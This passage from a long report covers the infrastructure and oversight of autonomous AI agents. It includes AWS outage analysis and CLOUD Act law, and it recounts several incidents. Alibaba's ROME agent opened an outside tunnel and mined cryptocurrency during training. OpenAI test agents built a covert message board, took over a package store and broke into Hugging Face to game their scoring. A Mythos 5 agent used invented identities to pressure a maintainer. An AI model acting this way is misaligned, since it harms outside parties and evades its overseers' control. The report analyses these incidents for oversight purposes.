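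According to earlier studies cited in the report, rollouts (the model's attempts at a task) use roughly 70% of the computing in this kind of training, and a single rollout stage can last hundreds of seconds. Alibaba's system therefore runs rollouts and parameter updates at the same time. It holds finished trajectories in a buffer and discards any that came from too old a version of the model.

ROCK, the program that manages the sandboxes, can run tens of thousands of them at once. Its control plane creates them and allocates machines, and each sandbox has its own rules for network access. *Let It Flow* presents these rules as a way to limit the harm a misbehaving agent can do. Users of commercial agents sometimes approve each command, but nobody could do that at this scale, so the limits have to work without human help.

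### What a time horizon measures

The most widely quoted measure of progress in this training is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, p is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Anthropic's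 Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart. This fits the pattern, since METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

A model's time horizon measures task length by how long the work would take a person. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, states that a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can run for 16 hours. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, so a 16-hour task might take an agent only a few hours. An agent can also run far longer than its horizon if the work divides into small pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, the Brazilian shop owner's price watch could continue for years, although each check would take a person about a minute.

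Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, wording that is easy to mistake for a measure of actual running time. Anthropic measured running time separately in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already work more independently than users allowed.

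The published horizons have risen quickly. In a 2025 paper, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. By May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

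On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand and should be used with some caution.

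The measure also favours the tasks models do best. The older tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR tried less structured tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

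Naam argues that horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research work, he finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of model ability are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

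Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would still leave a large gap, of three or four times. For an agent left alone overnight, the failure rate matters as much as the horizon, because half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon and nobody is there to notice.

### What the firewall found at Alibaba

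Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a service that monitors and filters network traffic, flagged a burst of security violations from the ROME team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. *Let It Flow* reports that the team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder.

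The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic. In the case the team found most striking, the agent opened a channel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside internet address, which could have given someone remote access to the machine. The team also observed the agent mining cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training.

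The report states that the task prompts included no instruction to do any of this and that the tasks did not require it. The authors infer from these observations that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to take dangerous, unauthorised actions spontaneously, and they call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of tool use. The logs support the claim that the agent issued the commands, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause.

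If the grader checked only whether the task was complete, mining would not have raised the score, so it is unclear why reinforcement learning would have encouraged it. The model might have reproduced text from its pretraining data, or followed instructions in a file it opened during a task. The team rules out the task prompts as the source but does not discuss these other possibilities. It clearly knew that files could mislead an agent, because it later planted malicious ones in practice tasks.

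Outsiders could not check much of this, because the account of the incident includes no dates, number of episodes or raw logs. It also omits how much computing the agent diverted, who controlled the outside address, which country that address was in, and whether the mining earned any money. The team used several models to generate practice data, but the account mentions only "the agent", not which model or version was running.

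Press reports filled some of these gaps with guesses. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on March 7, more than two months after the technical report. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) said that ROME "was stopped", but the team's account does not describe anyone stopping it. IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code* suggested that the model had apparently reasoned that more computing and money would help it do its job. The team reports no such reasoning. The incident also has an entry in an OECD database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated". All of these accounts rely on the developer's own report, so they add no independent evidence.

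That report is still worth taking seriously, because the team had little to gain by inventing a security failure on its own servers and describes how it ruled out the ordinary explanations.

The team responded by changing the model's training. It sorted the incidents from its logs into three groups: harmful actions, actions that broke operating rules, and behaviour that people could not trace or trust. It then built practice tasks with hidden security traps, wrote example solutions that avoided them, and added both to later training. This may make an agent less likely to try to leave a sandbox, but the account mentions no change to the sandboxes or the firewall, which would have to contain an agent that still tried.

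### Who can see an agent in training

Alibaba's team needed two sets of records to find the cause. The firewall alerts showed the traffic but not that a model was producing it. The training logs contained the agent's commands, but the team looked for them only after the alarm. Here the cloud provider and the developer belonged to the same group of companies. A developer that rents machines from an unrelated provider, perhaps in another country, would have to combine its logs with the provider's alerts. A provider that saw only the traffic might reasonably conclude that a criminal had broken into its customer's account.

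The case also shows that agents act unattended on networked machines during training. They run real commands, often before they have learned which actions to avoid. An agent in training has no user to approve a purchase or read an activity page, and no deployer chose to put it to work, so the developer is the obvious party to answer for it. If ROME had broken into a computer in another country, that country could have claimed jurisdiction, just as Japan could over the stolen price list. Testing carries similar risks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

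Developers also run large numbers of agents for their own work. Anthropic reports that it had about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. This self-reported figure depends on what the company counts as an agent. An agent that an engineer directs from minute to minute needs much less outside scrutiny than one that runs alone for days.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller project, an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. Together they worked for more than 800 hours, or about 90 hours each, and used roughly $18,000 of computing, about $22 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic chose the problem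 and published the result, so it may not be typical.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the outside organisation METR examined AI-assisted research at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had access to internal figures on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

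Readers cannot check most of the basis for these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which of them depended on redacted material. Outsiders have less than that for ROME, because the only account comes from the team that trained it.

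## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

An agent can wake or restart only if the region that hosts it is working. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted services there for about fourteen and a half hours. The outage interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

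### How a database lost its address

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of software keep those addresses up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, which run independently in case one fails, apply the plans.

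That night, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but the plan was long out of date by the time the Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address. Another Enactor had meanwhile installed a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other Enactor then deleted that old plan. This left DynamoDB's name with no address, and the automation could not install another plan.

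Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. New connections to DynamoDB failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as the old DNS answers stored on their machines expired.

### Why the recovery lasted until the afternoon

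The original fault lasted less than three hours, but it set off others that took much longer to clear.

| Service in Northern Virginia | Period of disruption (Pacific time) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, a database | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | New connections failed |
| EC2, virtual machines | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | New machines did not start, or had no network |
| Lambda, short programs that run on demand | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. | Errors and delays |
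| Container services | 11:45 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. | New containers did not start |
| Network Load Balancer, which spreads requests across servers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some connections failed |

EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it has to keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night while DynamoDB was down. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the management software, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

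EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so many new virtual machines started without a working connection. The load balancer's health checks sometimes failed on these machines and sometimes passed, and an automatic system kept removing healthy capacity from service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS gives three different times for the start of EC2's recovery (5:28 a.m., 10:37 a.m. and 12:01 p.m.), perhaps because it counts partial success differently, but consistently gives 1:50 p.m. for full recovery.

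An always-on agent is very vulnerable to this kind of failure because it needs computing power each time it wakes. Suppose the Brazilian shop owner's agent had used a new virtual machine in Northern Virginia for each morning's price check at 9 a.m. São Paulo time, which was 5 a.m. Pacific time. By then, the agent could have read its records again, but the virtual machine would probably not have started.

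The owner of an agent that was already running might have been unable to stop it. AWS says that a server without a lease needed a new one before the virtual machines on it could change state, and shutting down is such a change. If the agent's server had lost its lease, an order to shut down its virtual machine might have had no effect until engineers restored the lease.

### How the fault reached other regions

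People anywhere in the world could lose access to a website hosted in Northern Virginia. Some AWS customers whose machines were elsewhere also had trouble, because several AWS services each have only one control plane for all of the company's ordinary commercial regions. The control plane is the software that creates and configures resources. According to AWS's *Global services*, the control planes for its identity system, which manages users and permissions, and for Route 53, its DNS service, are both in Northern Virginia. The data plane, which does a service's everyday work, is spread across many locations. If the identity control plane fails, existing permissions should still work everywhere, but nobody can change them.

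In October the effects spread further than that design suggests. Some customers in other regions could not sign in to the AWS management console until 1:25 a.m. A defect in Redshift, a data analysis service, made it depend on the identity system in Northern Virginia, so for about an hour and a half customers in every region could not run queries with their usual identity credentials. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that held account data returned incorrect responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

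The AWS guide *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* (US-EAST-1 is the Northern Virginia region) advises customers to prepare everything they would need in an emergency beforehand. For example, they can create an emergency administrator account with full permissions and lock its password in a vault, because creating the account during an outage might fail.

A deployer who plans to stop an agent in Frankfurt in an emergency by changing its permissions also depends on a control plane in Virginia. A local switch would be safer, such as a record in Frankfurt that the harness must read before each tool call, halting if the record is set to "stop" or cannot be read.

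AWS has since reduced some of these dependencies. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025) introduces an option that lets customers regain control of their DNS records within a target of 60 minutes if Northern Virginia fails. The Stack reports that the option is free and keeps a copy of the records in Oregon, but customers have to turn it on. AWS also now handles requests for temporary credentials in the region where they originate, if that region is enabled by default.

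### What a second region is worth

A region that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

Suppose an agent has a standby copy in an equally reliable region, the copy can take over instantly, and the two regions fail independently. The chance that both are down at any moment is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year. AWS's *Availability* uses the same method.

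Now suppose both copies always need one control plane, which is available 99.95% of the time. The agent works only if the control plane and at least one region are working, so its availability is 0.9995 × 0.999999, or about 99.95%. It is down for about 4.4 hours a year. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the control plane, and adding a third or fourth region would not reduce it.

An agent that needs the control plane only to switch regions would be down for about 47 seconds a year if the control plane and the main region fail independently. But if the control plane is in the main region and always fails along with it, the agent can never switch when it needs to, and its downtime goes back to 8.8 hours. The location of the control plane can therefore matter more than the number of regions.

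Two regions of one provider are rarely independent, since they tend to run the same software. After the outage, AWS disabled its DynamoDB DNS automation worldwide, which suggests that other regions had the same defect. Switching between regions also takes time, and a single hour-long wait for a DNS change is over a hundred times as long as the 32 seconds in the ideal case.

The standby copy also needs up-to-date records. Customers who had copied their DynamoDB tables to other regions could still use those copies in October, but changes made in Northern Virginia were slow to reach them. An agent restarted from a delayed copy could therefore place a duplicate order, as it could after a crash before saving. And if the regions lose contact with each other, the standby cannot detect whether the main agent has stopped or is unreachable but still running, so both might act.

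Failover can also undo a lawful shutdown. If police seize a server in Frankfurt under a court order, software in Virginia may treat the seizure like a power cut and restart the agent on a standby server, so the order has to cover that server too.

### When a region loses its data

The October outage mainly cut customers off from their data and machines, whereas physical damage can also destroy the data. AWS regions contain several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and many customers keep copies of their data in more than one zone in case of a fire or power cut.

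In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to a company statement reported in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says the attacks disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on other zones in the region failed. The disruption was more local than in earlier software failures, according to Fortune (2026).

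The Bahrain region became unavailable in April, after a second zone failed. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to the region or to one UAE zone, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had already followed AWS's advice to move. AWS said it had tried every option for recovering the data of those who had not, and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent. If an agent's memory and schedules existed only in those data centers, no other region could restart it from where it had stopped.

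### Keeping an agent running and keeping its data in place

The obvious protection is a copy in another country, but rules on where data is stored may forbid one. Hadef & Partners, a law firm in the UAE, warns that automatically sending data abroad during a crisis can breach contracts and expose a company to criminal liability. After the March strikes, the UAE's central bank temporarily allowed banks to move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), but permission given after an attack helps only banks whose data survived.

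Europe has a similar conflict. Suppose a German employer runs an agent in Frankfurt that sorts job applications. If the Frankfurt site fails, a copy in Virginia can take over only if it has the applicants' details. EU data protection law allows personal data to leave the Union only under certain conditions, such as when the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, or when approved contract terms are in place. Copying the data to Virginia would also put it on US territory, where US authorities could enforce their orders directly.

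The ability to switch quickly makes this a permanent issue, because the standby must receive new records continuously. The employer would be sending applicants' data to Virginia every day in case the Frankfurt region failed. A standby in Ireland or France would keep the data inside the European Union, though under another country's courts.

### The US CLOUD Act

US law still applies to data kept in Frankfurt if the provider is American. US investigators had demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the Supreme Court was due to decide whether a US warrant could cover them. Before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which extended such warrants to data that US providers store abroad.

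The key provision of the CLOUD Act, quoted by Bitkower and Orpett, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the obligation therefore depends on the provider's control of the data rather than its location. To obtain the contents of communications, even from foreign servers, US investigators need a warrant from a US court, based on probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

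If an American provider hosts the German employer's agent in Frankfurt, the CLOUD Act already applies to the data before any move to Virginia. If a German provider with no US ties hosts it, moving to an American provider's machines would bring the data under the Act for the first time.

An agent's session log and memory would probably count as customer data. If an agent hosted in Germany broke into a company in Texas, a US prosecutor could get the log from an American provider without going through the German authorities. The log would help show what the agent had done, but the provision covers only preserving, backing up and disclosing data, so the prosecutor couldn't use it to shut the agent down.

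The Act can also apply to some European providers. According to Inside Privacy (2019), a US subsidiary can be ordered to hand over data held by its European parent if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of that data. An order may also require a provider to break the law of the country where the data is stored. The US law firm Skadden (2019) noted that the courts had not yet decided how the Act applies to such conflicts, or which US ties make a foreign provider subject to it.

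### What "sovereign" clouds change

Several providers now sell "sovereign clouds" in Europe. The term has no single legal meaning, but the providers generally promise to keep data in the region, employ local staff and separate the service from their other systems. Amazon's version is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud.

Such a service can make it easier to comply with location rules. If it has its own identity and DNS control planes, it can also keep working when Amazon's Northern Virginia region fails. Local staff and separate systems may make it harder for a foreign parent company to obtain customer data.

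None of this automatically takes an American-owned service outside the CLOUD Act. A US court would ask whether a company within its jurisdiction has possession, custody or control of the data, and a European address does not settle that. It would depend on facts such as who holds the encryption keys and whether the parent can order the European staff to hand over data. European ownership may offer stronger protection, provided the company has no US business through which a court could reach the data.

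Customers can encrypt stored data with keys that the provider never sees. This works well for an archive but less well for a running agent, because the model has to read the data to act on it. Unless special hardware protects the machine's memory, the provider could copy the data while the agent is using it.

Using a sovereign cloud can also mean giving up a second region. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Route 53* refers to the European Sovereign Cloud "Region" in the singular. If that is still the only region, a customer can keep copies in several of its availability zones, but the agent must either wait for recovery or restart outside the sovereign cloud if the whole region fails.

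## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents kept running for days when somebody should have stopped them, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face and OpenAI have each described the attack, and investigators from METR have read what the agents wrote to one another.

### The test

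OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it could decide which safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software packages. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to find out the most the models could do.

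About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use, though with more safeguards.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. If that is right, models must have found some of their "correct" answers in some other way.

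### Warnings before the attack

On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the shared store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

A monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym agents on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

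OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The repairs in early July treated the problem as a fault in the store, and the same models then went back to the same kind of task.

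### The attack of July 11 to 13

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests, some with budgets large enough to run for several days. On July 8, agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks, and on July 10 they obtained credentials for accounts there. Early on Saturday, July 11, an agent extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for other services.

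The known damage to customers was small. In a later forensic summary, Hugging Face reported that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them but could not identify it. The attack therefore lost most of its strength before either company is known to have acted against it.

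Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had taken over a Modal customer's sandbox and were using it as a base. Some agents kept running after that. One received an error message, took it to mean the server was busy, and planned to wait until the service recovered.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had detected the attack with the help of AI and first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines,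 and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents in later test runs were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. While investigating this activity, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package store.

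As at Alibaba, the traffic alone did not reveal that a model in a test was responsible. The companies had to compare Hugging Face's records of the intrusion with OpenAI's records of the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21, five days after the first disclosure.

### What METR found

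OpenAI let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work in its offices for six days between July 29 and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

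The investigators also reconstructed a motive, meaning the reasons that agents gave in their messages and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a second check of their transcripts would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags.

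Hundreds of the agents instead worked on ways to fool the check they expected. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents.

OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. The agents could already produce the flags, which fits better with the investigators' account. But each explanation could be true of different agents, and some did download private benchmark files.

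### What METR could and could not see

The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it acts). They estimate that this material covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all of them in six days. The team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it often adopted the agents' point of view. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had faked. All the fakes the team found were small tests of the method, but a more skilful fake would be harder to find.

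OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message board in May and most of the attack on its own systems. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked or how far the breach had gone. The investigators could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times.

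OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The team also admits it kept in mind that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from stored records. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on an AI system's summaries and on a few passages that people checked. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

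### What the hosting contributed

Running many copies of a model makes rare behaviour almost certain to appear. Suppose one agent in a thousand would think of leaving a message in the shared store. The chance that at least one of 10 agents would think of it is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Among 20,000 agents, at least one almost certainly would, and the expected number is about 20. In the July tests, agents started two separate boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

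The shared store then made one agent's discovery available to all the others. OpenAI had separated the sandboxes from each other much as Amazon separates its regions, and in both cases a common service undid some of the separation. With so many copies, some agents could also run experiments that were likely to ruin their own task and leave the results for the rest, which would have made little sense for an agent working alone.

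The agents also moved quickly, going from a first command to control of several clusters during a weekend night. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Training partly explains why the agents used the opportunity to attack another company. OpenAI reviewed the records of the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it, and received a reward. Alibaba's team warned about this weakness of automatic grading, but OpenAI has measured how the behaviour grew during training, which the account of ROME does not do.

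The design of the test also contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The instructions and software around the model may have mattered even more. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Its preliminary results showed that using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. But if the number of agents on the board had fallen by the same factor, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the board.

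### Who noticed first, and who could stop the agents

Weeks before the attack, OpenAI was the first to notice that its agents were misbehaving, but Hugging Face detected the break-in first. Six days after the attack ended, an alert from a different incident led OpenAI to discover its own role.

Only OpenAI could end the agents' runs. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild its machines, which protected its own systems but left the agents free to try elsewhere. Modal could close a sandbox on its platform. Law enforcement could have done little over that weekend, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were.

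Even OpenAI responded slowly after it was warned. Its tool raised the alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 5:37 p.m. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud and took full control of one of its servers.

OpenAI now has software that monitors the models' chains of thought and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff did receive an alert on June 27, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let them continue. The new rule helps mainly because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

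Which countries could claim jurisdiction is unclear, because the agents took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions that OpenAI's report does not name. Schneier asks why US prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread across the early internet. A US appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he intended the unauthorised access, even if he did not intend the damage. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes there was no malice. The decision to resume testing on July 7 would probably matter more in a negligence claim.

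### The UK institute's 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which seven models worked on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

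In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside targets. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so bad prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

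Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. That implies a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35), and zero for the other five models (0 of 44).

If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval around the overall rate would be about 5% to 14%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the number of actions is a poor guide to how many agents would start such behaviour on their own.

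The rate also applies only to these test conditions. A company's customer would normally have the filters switched on and a task that can be done, which would probably lower the rate. The customer might also leave an agent running for much longer, which might raise it. The size of these effects cannot be estimated from the 122 runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

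AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert on July 28, far faster than OpenAI had managed nine days earlier. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected odd traffic.

AISI's post mentions that Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said the AISI case and another involving Irregular, an AI security company, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

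### What OpenAI stopped afterwards

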